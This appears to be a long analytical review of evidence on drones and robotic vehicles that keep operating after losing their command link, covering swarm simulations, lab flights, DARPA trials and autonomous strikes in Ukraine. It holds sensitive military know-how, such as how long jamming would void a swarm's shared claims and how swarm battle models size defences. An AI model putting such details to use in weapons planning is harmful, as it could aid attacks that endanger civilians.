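Most tests used 34 drones and 34 positions. In the hardest conditions, a drone's radio reached only ten times the drone's radius, half of all messages were lost, and each drone had only partial information. The network sometimes split into separate groups. Even so, the drones filled 95 per cent of the positions within the time limit in 95 per cent of 240 runs, and a better-tuned version did so in 99 per cent. An auction method whose claims never expired succeeded in only about 5 per cent, because a single outdated claim could block a position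 permanently.

Horaira then destroyed half the drones without signalling the loss to the rest. The positions had a fixed order of importance, so any number of surviving drones could draw a coarser version of the picture by filling the most important ones. In milder conditions, with one message in ten lost, the survivors refilled at least 90 per cent of those positions in 96 per cent of runs. When three-quarters of the fleet was destroyed, they did so in 71 per cent. They recovered slowly from the loss of half the fleet, taking a median of 186 time steps, compared with 27 for a central planner with perfect information. The method also scaled to 300 drones, which formed the picture in all 24 runs.

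### How fading claims expose a dead drone

The survivors never receive news of a death. They infer it as follows:

1. Every drone keeps a table of the positions. For each one, the table lists which drone claims it, how strong the claim is and when that drone last renewed it.
2. A drone that holds a position renews its claim at every time step. The claim gets stronger, up to a limit, the longer the drone stays.
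3. Neighbours exchange tables. A drone that passes on someone else's claim also copies the original renewal time, so a claim never becomes fresher by being repeated.
4. When a drone dies, the renewals stop, and its claim fades in every surviving table. In the main version, the claim loses half its strength about every 18 steps. After 79 steps it is below 5 per cent, and survivors in less important positions can treat the place as free.
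5. One of those survivors moves in and makes its own claim. If two try, they compare claims when they next exchange tables, and a shared rule makes one of them give way.

Waiting for old claims to fade takes up about 40 per cent of the median repair time. A shorter half-life would speed up repairs but, like any shorter time-out, would make the fleet more often classify working drones as failed.

Random message loss rarely causes that mistake. If half of all messages are lost independently, the chance that a drone misses 18 in a row from a given neighbour is about 1 in 260,000. Even with 80 per cent loss, the chance is about 2 per cent. But a jammer can block every message for as long as it transmits. At Horaira's illustrative rate of ten steps a second, 13 seconds of complete jamming would void every claim a drone had received from others. The drone would then have no record that any drone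 beyond the range of its own sensors was alive, and might head for a position that another drone still held. Horaira's simulator drops each message independently, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't cover complete jamming.

Forgetting claims can even lower the success rate. In a separate test with a very short radio range and 80 per cent message loss, the auction method whose claims never expired succeeded in 97 per cent of runs, compared with 77 per cent for Horaira's main version and 7 per cent for a tuned auction method with fading claims. The best setting therefore depends on how heavily the enemy jams communications.

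A silent drone always leaves a gap in a picture, but silence wouldn't show whether an interceptor that destroys itself on impact had hit its target or been shot down on the way. If one interceptor hit its target and another was shot down, the survivors would see both claims fade and might send replacements after both targets, unless they could observe which target was still flying.

### What contact between units is worth

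A drone that loses contact with its partners can predict what they would have sent, rather than assume they have been destroyed. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, trained three simulated drones to do this while mapping an area divided into 2,500 squares. Each drone keeps a compressed memory of what it has seen and received. If it receives nothing from either partner, it uses that memory to generate a substitute for the missing message. The substitute influences where the drone flies but is never added to its map, so guesses are not recorded as fact. A weapon that guessed at its partners' movements would likewise need to keep those guesses separate from its records of who is hostile.

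The drones covered 91 per cent of the area when links failed at random 30 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent with constant contact and 83 per cent with none. When Karakasis and Saad replaced the prediction with a blank message, coverage fell to 70 per cent and collisions rose from about 9 to 55 per episode. The drones did worse than with no contact at all, apparently because they treated the blank as information.

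Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so the difference between 91 and 92 per cent means little. The gaps in contact were also mostly short. If links failed only at random, a drone would lose both partners at once in 9 per cent of steps at a 30 per cent failure rate, and in 25 per cent of steps at the highest rate tested, 50 per cent. For long, complete jamming, the 83 per cent figure is a better guide.

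Contact matters much more when a unit's findings are lost if it is destroyed. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated 4 to 20 underwater vehicles searching an area while random events destroyed some of them. Part of the area counted as searched only if the results reached base. In one version, neighbours shared data when their paths came within a few metres of each other, and survivors took over lost vehicles' work. In the other, the vehicles never communicated.

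The results depend on how much area the fleet could sweep within its vehicles' expected lifetime. By Clark and colleagues' formula, a fleet with occasional contact needed enough vehicles to sweep the whole area about twice in that time, while a fleet without contact needed enough to sweep it more than twenty times. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of communication, because the simulation assumes that news of a loss reaches the whole fleet instantly. Still, the tenfold difference from such brief exchanges suggests that a fallback fleet would be much less effective if jamming cut its unit-to-unit links as well as its command link.

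Interception allows less time to recover from a missed message. In *Shepherd Grid Strategy*, Kriuk and Kriuk (2025) simulated four interceptors chasing one evasive drone. Their coordinated method surrounds the target and then sends in one interceptor, while a central controller and the individual machines share control. They counted a trial as successful if an interceptor came within five metres of the target, without requiring that it destroy the target. Over 100 trials per condition, the coordinated method succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for conventional pursuit.

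The researchers then dropped up to 80 per cent of the messages between interceptors. With 20 to 40 per cent missing, the coordinated method succeeded in 85 to 90 per cent of trials, compared with 45 to 50 per cent for conventional pursuit. The coordinated method stayed above 80 per cent until message loss reached 60 per cent, after which both methods got much worse. Because a centre still had some role, the trials only partly tested a decentralised fleet.

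The general trend is more believable than the figures. Kriuk and Kriuk describe the advantage as 20 to 25 percentage points at every level of message loss, but their own numbers imply 35 to 45 points at moderate loss. They also claim a mathematical guarantee that the target can't escape, but their geometry doesn't support it. The four interceptors form a ring with a radius of 40 metres, and each covers a circle with a radius of 25 metres, so a target in the middle is outside every circle and there are gaps between neighbouring circles.

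### Battles between simulated swarms

A fallback fleet also has to survive long enough to be useful. In another simulation by Clark and colleagues, attacking drones flew towards a base and steered around any defender in their path, while the defenders flew towards the centre of the attacking group. In an example with 40 drones on each side and identical weapons, the attackers' only advantage was this steering, and they destroyed every defender and then the base.

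The resulting formula implies that, with equal weapons, the defence needs about 1.65 defenders for each attacker, or 83 against 50. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces that number by only about a third. These numbers may be too low, since the curve fitted to the results has at least a fifth of the attackers surviving with that many defenders. Clark and colleagues stress that the formula describes their model and isn't a general law of drone warfare.

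Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, show how a common simulation shortcut can produce badly misleading results. In their model too, attackers steer away from defenders. The shortcut tracks each defender's probability of being alive, but leaves it repelling attackers at full strength even when that probability is close to zero. A program that searches for the best defence then finds defences that rely on dead defenders to herd attackers away from the base. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding".

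Walton and colleagues calculated how many defenders were needed to protect a base from 50 attackers whose weapons had a 10 per cent longer range. The shortcut gave 21. Two corrected models, which reduce or remove a defender's influence as its chance of survival falls, gave 52 and 65. When the defenders had the range advantage instead, the corrected answers fell to 37 and 30, but the shortcut still gave 21, which is a reason to doubt it.

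The corrected models agreed much better with simulations that removed drones at random and kept them out of the fight, but this only compares one kind of simulation with another. Walton and colleagues warn against using their figures to size a real force before experiments have calibrated the model. Flights could test how the vehicles move, sense and avoid each other, but they couldn't easily test the casualty rates, because software would have to decide which drones counted as destroyed, using the rates the model already assumes.

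Neither set of battle simulations cuts the links between units. The simulations examine how many machines a defence needs, but not how many more it would need under jamming.

### Real drones without radio or satellite positioning

The best evidence that coordination developed in simulation can work on real machines comes from Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*. They trained the control software in a simulator and then flew it on five drones, indoors and outdoors, among obstacles. The drones exchanged no messages and used no outside positioning system. Only one drone, the leader, knew the route. The others used laser scanners to locate and stay close to their neighbours. They did not know which drone was leading, but the group still followed it to its destination.

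Their design omits matching neighbours' velocity, one of the flocking rules that Enloe recommends for military swarms. Followers that match the group's average movement respond too slowly when the leader turns, and may lose it. Relying on an unmarked leader is also an obvious weakness in war, because if an enemy shoots the leader down, the followers can still fly as a group but have no information about where to go.

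In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to a military one. Three small drones circled a moving ground vehicle to protect it from a fourth. They exchanged no messages with each other or with the vehicle. When the attacker came within 3.5 metres, they surrounded it, and once it was within a metre of the vehicle, they closed in as if to ram the attacker. To save the equipment, the drones stopped just short of a collision and landed.

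The whole sequence worked, and the defenders' estimates of the attacker's position were usually within a few centimetres. The defenders aimed to stay 120 degrees apart around the vehicle, but the gaps varied between 60 and 180 degrees when it changed speed. Silveria and colleagues report detailed measurements but no success rate over repeated attacks.

The laboratory setup also made the defenders' task easier. The defenders were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a camera system in the room measured the distances between the machines, and the researchers added artificial errors. The defenders also had an unlimited, unobstructed field of view. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.36 metres a second, and the attacker took about 40 seconds from first encirclement to reach the inner zone. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cross 3.5 metres in about an eighth of a second.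 A full-size system would use larger zones, but it would also need sensors that could find a fast drone at that distance.

*Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) describes an experiment in which three hovering drones switched off satellite positioning to imitate jamming. They measured their positions relative to each other, kept their formation and didn't collide. But they could not measure the group's location, and the whole formation drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 metres a second. The same drift could have carried a fleet out of a zone its commanders had confined it to, if the zone's edge was 50 metres away.

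In these flights, groups of up to five real drones navigated and kept formation. They don't show that real drones can share out many tasks or recover from heavy losses. Horaira leaves real flights to future work, and his simulated drones move in two dimensions, act in step and measure nearby positions perfectly, with no wind or battery limits. His hardest test may be harsher than reality in one respect, because a radio range of ten drone radii is only 2.5 metres for a drone half a metre wide. Nobody can calculate from these differences how 300 real drones would perform.

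### Enemies, bystanders and mistaken targets

The designs differ most in what they take away from the fleet and in how the opponent behaves.

| Study | Task and units | Contact or positioning removed | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horaira | Form a picture; usually 34 simulated drones, up to 300 | Central control; up to 80% of messages | None, but drones die without warning |
| Karakasis and Saad | Map an area; 3 simulated drones | Links between drones, at random or entirely | None |
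| Clark and colleagues, search | Search an area; 4–20 simulated vehicles | All contact between vehicles, in one version | None, but vehicles are lost at random |
| Clark and colleagues, battle | Defend a base; 30–400 simulated defenders against 50–100 attackers | Nothing | Steers around defenders |
| Kriuk and Kriuk | Catch one drone; 4 simulated interceptors | 0–80% of messages | Dodges when interceptors approach |
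| Walton and colleagues | Defend a base; up to 200 simulated defenders against 2,066 attackers | Nothing | Steers away from defenders |
| Choi, Ko and colleagues | Fly to a destination; 5 real drones | Messages between drones; satellite positioning | None |
| Silveria and colleagues | Protect a vehicle; 3 real drones against 1 | Messages between drones; satellite positioning | Changes height at random |
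| *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* | Hold formation; 3 real drones | Satellite positioning | None |

Kriuk and Kriuk simulate the most responsive opponent in these studies. Their target switches between normal flight, evasion and emergency escape depending on how close the interceptors are, and looks for gaps between them, but it follows fixed rules. No enemy in any of these studies learns how the fleet behaves and changes tactics, or times its jamming to do the most damage.

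An enemy who did adapt would look for conditions that the designers hadn't prepared for, and one of Horaira's tests suggests this could work well. He tuned the software on two shapes, a star and a heart, under moderate conditions only, and it then did better than the hand-chosen settings under those conditions. In the hardest conditions, it never formed the heart in 30 runs, even though it had been tuned on that shape, while the hand-chosen settings succeeded in 63 per cent of runs. Tuning over a wider range of conditions fixed this in the simulation, but designers can't tune for jamming they haven't anticipated.

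None of the eight studies includes civilians. Friendly forces appear only as something to protect, such as the ground vehicle or the base, and are marked as friendly in the software from the start. No friendly unit enters the fight, where the fleet might mistake it for an enemy. No study tests whether an operator could recall the fleet partway through.

These studies also leave out target identification. In the battle simulations, every drone knows which side every other drone is on, and in Clark and colleagues' version each drone fires at the nearest enemy. Silveria and colleagues assume a working detection system and don't test it. Their defenders target any drone that the system flags as an intruder once it comes within a metre of the vehicle, so the safety of a friendly drone delivering supplies would depend entirely on the detection system.

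Good coordination can make identification errors more harmful. Suppose two of the 20 objects in the earlier interception example are airliners that the software has labelled as drones. If each interceptor chose a target at random, there would be about a 36 per cent chance that a given airliner would not be attacked. A perfectly coordinated fleet would assign one interceptor to each object, so it would always attack both airliners.

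## Field trials and wartime use of drones and vehicles without a link

Field trials and the war in Ukraine have tested drones under some conditions that the laboratory flights left out, including wind, real jamming and live warheads. What they show about the fallback depends on how much the operators left to the machine. A drone may only have to navigate, or steer itself the last few hundred metres to a target its pilot has marked. It may instead have to choose the target itself, or divide several targets with other drones.

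Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. They discuss guidance after a lost connection, weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and swarms as separate cases. Success with one kind also doesn't show that another would work. If ten thousand drones finished attacks their pilots had begun, that would be no evidence that one of them could find a target alone.

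### American trials before the war in Ukraine

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested drones in almost exactly the situation in the fallback argument through a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018 and 2019, up to six real drones flew alongside as many as 24 simulated ones. One person set their objectives, and the testers then degraded or cut communications and satellite navigation. The drones divided the work among themselves, searched for planned and unexpected targets, and made mock attacks through simulated air defences. DARPA reported that they kept to the mission plan without live human direction.

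CODE is one of the closest public tests of a fleet that starts under command and continues without it. But at full size, four-fifths of the fleet was simulated, and nobody fired a weapon. The agency that paid for the software also announced the results.

A second DARPA programme, OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), aimed to use swarms of up to 250 small flying and driving robots in city streets. The contractor Raytheon BBN reported that one operator directed 130 real machines and 30 simulated ones at the last field experiment, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots found many of the objects they were looking for by reading AprilTags, printed square codes similar to QR codes. Cameras read these codes with very few errors, but enemy vehicles don't carry them and may be camouflaged. The programme therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the robots can recognise a real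 target, although it is good evidence on how many machines one person can direct.

### Finding the way without satellite signals

Some Ukrainian drones can follow a set route without constant human control. They compare camera images with stored satellite maps, so they can keep going when jamming blocks satellite navigation, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on one by Business Insider.

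A drone that recognises a landmark below it, such as a road junction, can correct its drift and tell whether it has left the area its commanders allowed. This solves the problem of the three test drones that held formation while the whole group drifted 100 metres. The method works less well over open water, fresh snow or thick cloud, where the drone has little to recognise.

Russia appears to use the same technique. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators found terrain images on small computers recovered from Russian drones that struck the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026. CSIS describes navigation assistance in Ukraine as routine. Evidence from both sides, some of it recovered from wreckage, makes this the best-supported ability after simple behaviours such as hovering or returning home.

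### Finishing an attack that a pilot began

Many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". The operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Software on the drone then follows that object from one frame to the next and corrects the flight path until impact. If jamming then cuts the video or control signal, the drone keeps following the target.

The link often fails in the last seconds of flight, even without jamming. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that loses contact 300 metres from its target has about 11 seconds left to fly. A truck moving at 10 metres a second covers more than 100 metres in that time, so a drone that held its course would miss.

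Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator, told Business Insider that the Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, works this way. It communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal but can lose the signal in a sharp turn or steep dive. 24 Канал lists similar products from Ukrainian companies, including F-Drones' LITAVR and the TFL-1, a module from The Fourth Law that fits several types of drone. Zhluktenko stressed that these aren't fully autonomous weapons, because the operator makes the final choice of target.

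The lock doesn't check the pilot's choice of target, so if the pilot marks a civilian van, the drone follows it. The drone can also lose its target behind smoke or trees, or switch to a similar object nearby. But such mistakes usually happen near where the pilot meant to attack and within seconds of the decision, because the drone isn't searching for targets.

The most famous example is Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones to Russian airbases in lorries and launched them at parked bombers. 24 Канал reports that drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and hit designated targets automatically. President Zelensky said that Ukraine had used 117 drones with a corresponding number of operators, so the fleet was not fully autonomous. Satellite photographs later confirmed that aircraft had burned, though fewer than Ukraine claimed, but they can't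 show which drones had lost contact before they struck. Parked bombers are also among the easiest targets for a recognition program because they are large, stationary and in places planners know in advance.

### How much does guidance improve the hit rate?

Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, gave the most quoted figures in an earlier CSIS report, published in March 2025. She put the success rate of drones in Ukraine at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need an average of about 6.7 drones for each success without autonomous navigation and about 1.3 with it.

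A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small first-person-view drones, which pilots fly through a video feed, failed to reach their targets. This is consistent with Bondar's lower figure, because some drones that arrive will miss or fail to explode.

Her higher figure is harder to interpret. A target lock helps only a drone that has come within sight of its target with a working video feed. If most drones are lost earlier in the flight, improving the last 300 metres cannot raise the overall rate to 75 per cent. Either most failures happen near the end, or better navigation also saves many drones on the way, or the higher figure covers only drones that got close. The number of drones a commander should send depends on which explanation is correct.

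The comparison also isn't a controlled trial. Units that get newer drones may have better pilots and may choose different targets. To isolate the effect, someone would have to fly the same model against the same kinds of target under the same jamming, with the aid switched on at random for half the flights. The size of the effect isn't established, but its direction is very believable, since soldiers keep using the aids and several companies sell them.

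24 Канал reports a Ukrainian defence ministry statement that new technology automates up to 95 per cent of the process of intercepting an enemy drone, leaving the operator only to pick the target. That figure describes how much of the work the machine does and doesn't indicate its hit rate, though the two are easily confused.

### Drones that choose their own targets

There is much less evidence on machines that have to find their own targets. The earliest detailed case is a Ukrainian test from 2024, which Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, made public in June 2026 when he described it to New Scientist. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones had no video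 feed or other link. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial.

Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and found two dead Russian soldiers. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that nobody knows how effective the drones were compared with piloted ones. Even by Kokhanovskyy's account, at most two of the ten drones are known to have killed anyone, and it is unknown what the other eight hit. The test also left out the hardest part of target selection, since a drone that may attack anything it finds does not have to tell a soldier from a farmer.

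A better-documented case is the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. The weapon was a Molniya, a small winged drone. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators think it had no pilot because the Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. In the wreckage they found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular site, where software was to choose the final target, such as a propane tank.

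The missing antennas make a remote pilot very unlikely, but the claim that the software could recognise propane tanks rests on what Ukrainian experts say they found in its code. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. According to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a Norwegian agency report published by Digi.no, Bondar told the newspaper that the Nvidia parts were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI.

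What went wrong is less clear. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes an explosion near the petrol station. Digi.no adds that the drone was trying to reach the station when it crashed into a wall, and that its debris killed the three civilians. If so, they died because the drone failed to steer, not because its software classified them as targets. A person had also already sent it to a petrol station in a city. The case is strong evidence that Russia has used such weapons around civilians, but weaker evidence of how well the software selects targets.

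A failed drone can also reveal a lot to the enemy. The computer's contents weren't encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could study the stored images and the kinds of target the software looked for. An enemy with that information could build decoys. The simulations didn't include this risk, because no simulated opponent took a drone apart.

The V2U, the Russian drone that reportedly finds and attacks targets without an operator, seems to use similar parts. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that it contained a Jetson Orin computer and navigated mainly by camera. CSIS judged that the V2U comes closest to full autonomy, but that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous weapon yet. That judgement still stands after the later findings from Zaporizhzhia, because a person chose the site and programmed the route. But the findings strongly suggest that machine selection of the final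 target has moved beyond the laboratory.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's recently dismissed defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza found no reports that these systems had killed anyone. Ukrainian soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) say that people still decide whether to attack.

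### The Swedish test

In September 2026 several outlets reported that a Swedish drone had chosen its own target and bombed it during a January test on a snowy range. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) describes a BAE Systems ALMA drone running software from the Swedish company Scaleout. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and pressed a button to start it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map that a human had drawn.

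The headline of Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, includes the phrase "zero external comms", but InternetUA reports that the connection stayed up throughout and that a pilot stood by to take over. Both can be true if the software did all its work on board and didn't use the link. In that case, the test shows that a small computer can find and rank targets without outside help. Nobody jammed the drone, and the test doesn't show how it behaves when it loses a link it has been using.

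The pilot also made the test much safer than a fallback would be, because someone could have stopped the strike if the software had ranked a parked ambulance first. One success against a military vehicle on a range isn't enough to establish an error rate, and the reports mention no civilian vehicles among the objects. BAE, which made the drone, didn't mention the strike in its press release about the three-day event. That may mean nothing, since about 20 companies took part, but it leaves the software company's account without BAE's support.

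### Several drones sharing the work

The group of about six Molniyas that flew over Zaporizhzhia may not have been a swarm. If none of them transmitted, they couldn't have exchanged claims or bids by radio, and they may just have taken off together with the same program. As in the example of the split interceptors, identical rules can be worse than random choice, because every drone that sees the same propane tank may attack it.

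Ukrainian observers have described coloured markings on the wings of V2U drones, which might let drones in a group recognise each other by camera. If that is their purpose, the drones could keep formation without radio, as five laboratory drones did with laser scanners. Keeping formation would still be a much more limited ability than dividing up a list of targets.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate groups of drones. A typical mission used three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People chose the target area and approved the attack, and the drones coordinated the order and timing of their strikes. This is the clearest public account of coordination in combat, but the figures come from the company and its users, and the drones depended on radio contact with each other.

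An American live-fire test in Florida on 13 January 2026 was similar in scale. Prus, in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, reports the software company Auterion's announcement that one operator used three drones to destroy three separate targets. According to Defense and Munitions, a trade publication, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the attacks, while the software handled navigation, formation and final guidance and kept the drones from conflicting with one another. With three drones and three targets, the software didn't have to handle a missing drone or an outdated claim on a target. The accounts don't describe any attempt to cut the links.

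The trial that L3Harris and Shield AI announced in July 2026 comes closer to machines reacting to one another's discoveries. L3Harris makes the Green Wolf drones used in the trial, and Shield AI makes Hivemind, the software that directed them. РБК-Україна's *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини* (2026), drawing on the L3Harris press release, describes what happened:

1. A drone detected and analysed radio emissions that represented threats on the test range.
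2. It passed the information through DiSCO, a network that connects electronic warfare equipment.
3. Hivemind sent other drones around the threat through a safe zone, changing their routes in flight without an operator.

Łysoń (2026) explains in *Wyjątkowe możliwości prowadzenia wojny. Drony zrobiły coś, czego nikt się nie spodziewał* that this saves time because an operator would otherwise have to analyse the signals, draw new routes and send one to each aircraft. РБК-Україна introduces the trial as one in which drones detected and neutralised threats, but the last step it lists is a change of route, and nobody reported a strike.

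The drones also needed a working network. Łysoń describes DiSCO as designed to survive the loss of individual members, which is different from surviving jamming that blocks every member at once. A test of such jamming would use the same threat but jam the network before the warning got through. The second group of drones would keep flying towards the threat with old information, as Gilbert and Lynch's theorem implies.

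The US Navy is working on similar coordination for larger aircraft. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) reports a second successful demonstration off California in December 2025 that included a jet-powered target drone. The Navy calls it a step towards future aircraft, not a capability ready for use.

### Ground vehicles

Ground vehicles lose contact more easily than aircraft because their antennas sit close to the ground. The horizon formula given earlier gives a line of sight of less than 9 kilometres on flat land between a vehicle antenna 1 metre high and an operator's antenna 2 metres high. Hills, trees and buildings usually cut the link at much shorter distances.

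Russia tried the Uran-9, a robotic combat vehicle, in Syria in 2018. A Russian military research institute reported that operators could control it over only 300 to 500 metres in built-up areas, instead of the several kilometres they had expected. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The report is more convincing than most in this field because a Russian institute had little reason to invent failures of a Russian weapon.

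A ground vehicle that loses contact can stop, which an aeroplane can't do. Stopping is often good enough for a supply robot, though a stationary vehicle may block a road or be captured. If it keeps driving, it has to deal with ditches, mud, wire and rubble that may not be on any map. Aerial drones avoid nearly all of these obstacles.

Two DARPA desert races showed that autonomous driving is hard but can improve quickly. No vehicle finished the 2004 course of about 230 kilometres, and the best covered less than 12. A year later, five finished a course of 212 kilometres. The vehicles had no remote drivers, so the races were a fair test of driving without a link. But the organisers had prepared the routes and gave each team a list of coordinates shortly before the start, whereas shelling can repeatedly change a battlefield route.

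In Ukraine, people generally still operate the guns. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) shows a machine-gun turret on a robotic vehicle, controlled by an operator with a tablet, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away. Units began fielding such turrets in 2024. The CSIS paper says ground robots are also used to evacuate casualties, carry supplies, and lay or clear mines. A robot can do most of these jobs without deciding whom to shoot.

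In September 2026, Fedorov announced an "Army of Robots" intended to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). The robots in his announcement video were AI-generated and hypothetical. Norway and Sweden have tried real ground vehicles working together with aerial drones, according to hartpunkt's *Drohnenkriegsführung* (2026). A drone overhead could spot obstacles and relay a signal that a hill would otherwise block, so this pairing may do more to keep ground vehicles connected than to help them operate without a link.

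### Boats and underwater vehicles

The open sea has few obstacles, and autonomous boats have travelled much farther than ground robots. In 2021 the US Defense Department reported that its test vessel Nomad had travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, 98 per cent of it in autonomous mode. People could still monitor the ship and take over. The voyage is strong evidence that an autonomous vessel can navigate and keep running over long distances, but it provides no evidence that one can fight without contact.

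A small quadcopter that loses its link runs out of power in minutes, but a boat may have fuel for weeks. The boat can drift into a shipping lane or reach another country's waters long after its operation has ended. An expiry time set before launch is therefore more important for a boat, which also needs a safe way to shut down.

Ukraine's remotely steered boats have sunk Russian warships in the Black Sea, but they depend heavily on satellite links. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk describes an attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in September 2022 in which drone boats lost their Starlink connection near Crimea and washed ashore. Isaacson later clarified that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the service covered the area. The link failed because a private company hadn't enabled it there, not because of Russian jamming. Boats that could continue without a link towards ships their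 operators had already chosen might have completed the attack, although ships can move during a long approach.

Underwater vehicles, by contrast, routinely lose contact, because seawater blocks most radio signals within a few metres and sound carries little information. Navies have therefore used machines without continuous links for decades. A submarine can steer a heavy torpedo through a wire, and if the wire breaks, the torpedo can continue with its own sonar. This is a fallback in the strict sense, because the autonomous mode follows a commanded one. But it involves a single weapon that runs for minutes after a crew has chosen its target, so it offers little support for a group of vehicles that would hunt for days.

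### Fibre-optic cable and relay drones

Armies can also avoid jamming by not using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries commands to the drone and clear video back, so jammers cannot block them. It also keeps the drone connected below the horizon, where a radio link would fail. Both sides in Ukraine have used such drones in large numbers since 2024, commonly with cables 10 to 20 kilometres long.

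The idea has spread to other armies. In an announcement carried by Battle Updates, the American firm Neros says that early partners have already deployed its Archer Fiber drone and that orders are open for delivery in 2026. Neros gives no success rate, but the wide use of such drones in Ukraine is better evidence that they work than the announcement is.

The spool of fibre-optic cable takes up weight that could go to a warhead or a battery. The cable can snag on trees or break, and a drone that turns sharply may fly into it. Most importantly, the cable doesn't reduce the number of people needed. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike with one first-person-view drone, so 100 such drones in the air at once would require 300 to 600. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that autonomy is useful partly because it lets one operator control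 more machines.

Relay drones keep the radio link but shorten or raise its path. A relay at 500 metres could have line of sight to a 10-metre mast up to 92 kilometres away and to an attack drone at 20 metres up to 97 kilometres away. Without the relay, the mast and the attack drone lose line of sight to each other at 27 kilometres. A relay close to the attack drone also makes jamming harder. A signal from a relay 2 kilometres away arrives with 100 times the power of one from an operator 20 kilometres away, assuming the same transmitter and antennas. This gives the enemy a good reason to shoot down the relay, and if they do, every drone that depends on it loses contact at once.

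These alternatives bear on the fallback argument's last premise, that fighting on without an operator is better than keeping the operator connected. Against local jamming over a range of 20 kilometres, fibre already keeps the decision with a human, who can call off an attack until the last seconds. If the cable snaps near the end, a drone that also has a target lock can still finish the attack. The case for independent target selection is stronger where cables can't reach, where one operator must direct dozens of machines, or where no operator is left alive.

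### Missing failures

Manufacturers reported most of the trials of their own systems, and they choose what to announce. If a company flew 20 tests and six worked, it could issue accurate press releases about only those six, and readers could not tell its system from one that never failed. Nearly all the accounts above omit the number of attempts, which readers need to judge reliability.

Evidence from combat is biased in a different way. Armies publish videos of drones hitting tanks, but a drone with no link sends no video, whether it hits or misses. So the weapons most relevant to the fallback leave the least evidence. When investigators recover one, it is often because it failed to explode. Successful ones destroy their own computers in the blast, and those that fly off course may lie where nobody looks for them.

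Official claims can be even harder to test. Dubovyk (2026), in *CIA Director*, reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said Ukrainian AI-guided drones had cut the average battlefield survival time of Russian recruits to 20 to 30 minutes. Outsiders can't see the records behind that figure. Even if it is right, it doesn't separate the effect of AI guidance from the effect of hundreds of thousands of drones, most of them piloted.

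The table first lists cases with no reported coordination between drones, then cases in which several drones worked together. Each group starts with the least autonomous case.

| Case | Left to the machine | Command link | Who reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with target lock | Final approach to a chosen target | Lost to jamming or during the dive | Soldiers and manufacturers |
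| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia | Navigation and choice of final target at a chosen site | None from launch | Ukrainian officials and investigators |
| ALMA, Sweden | Choice of target within a mapped area | Working, with a pilot on standby | Software company |
| Aero Center, 2024 | Attack on anything within an area | None from launch | Manufacturer |
| Green Wolf | Shared warnings and new routes, no strike | Not needed for rerouting; network between drones working | Manufacturers |
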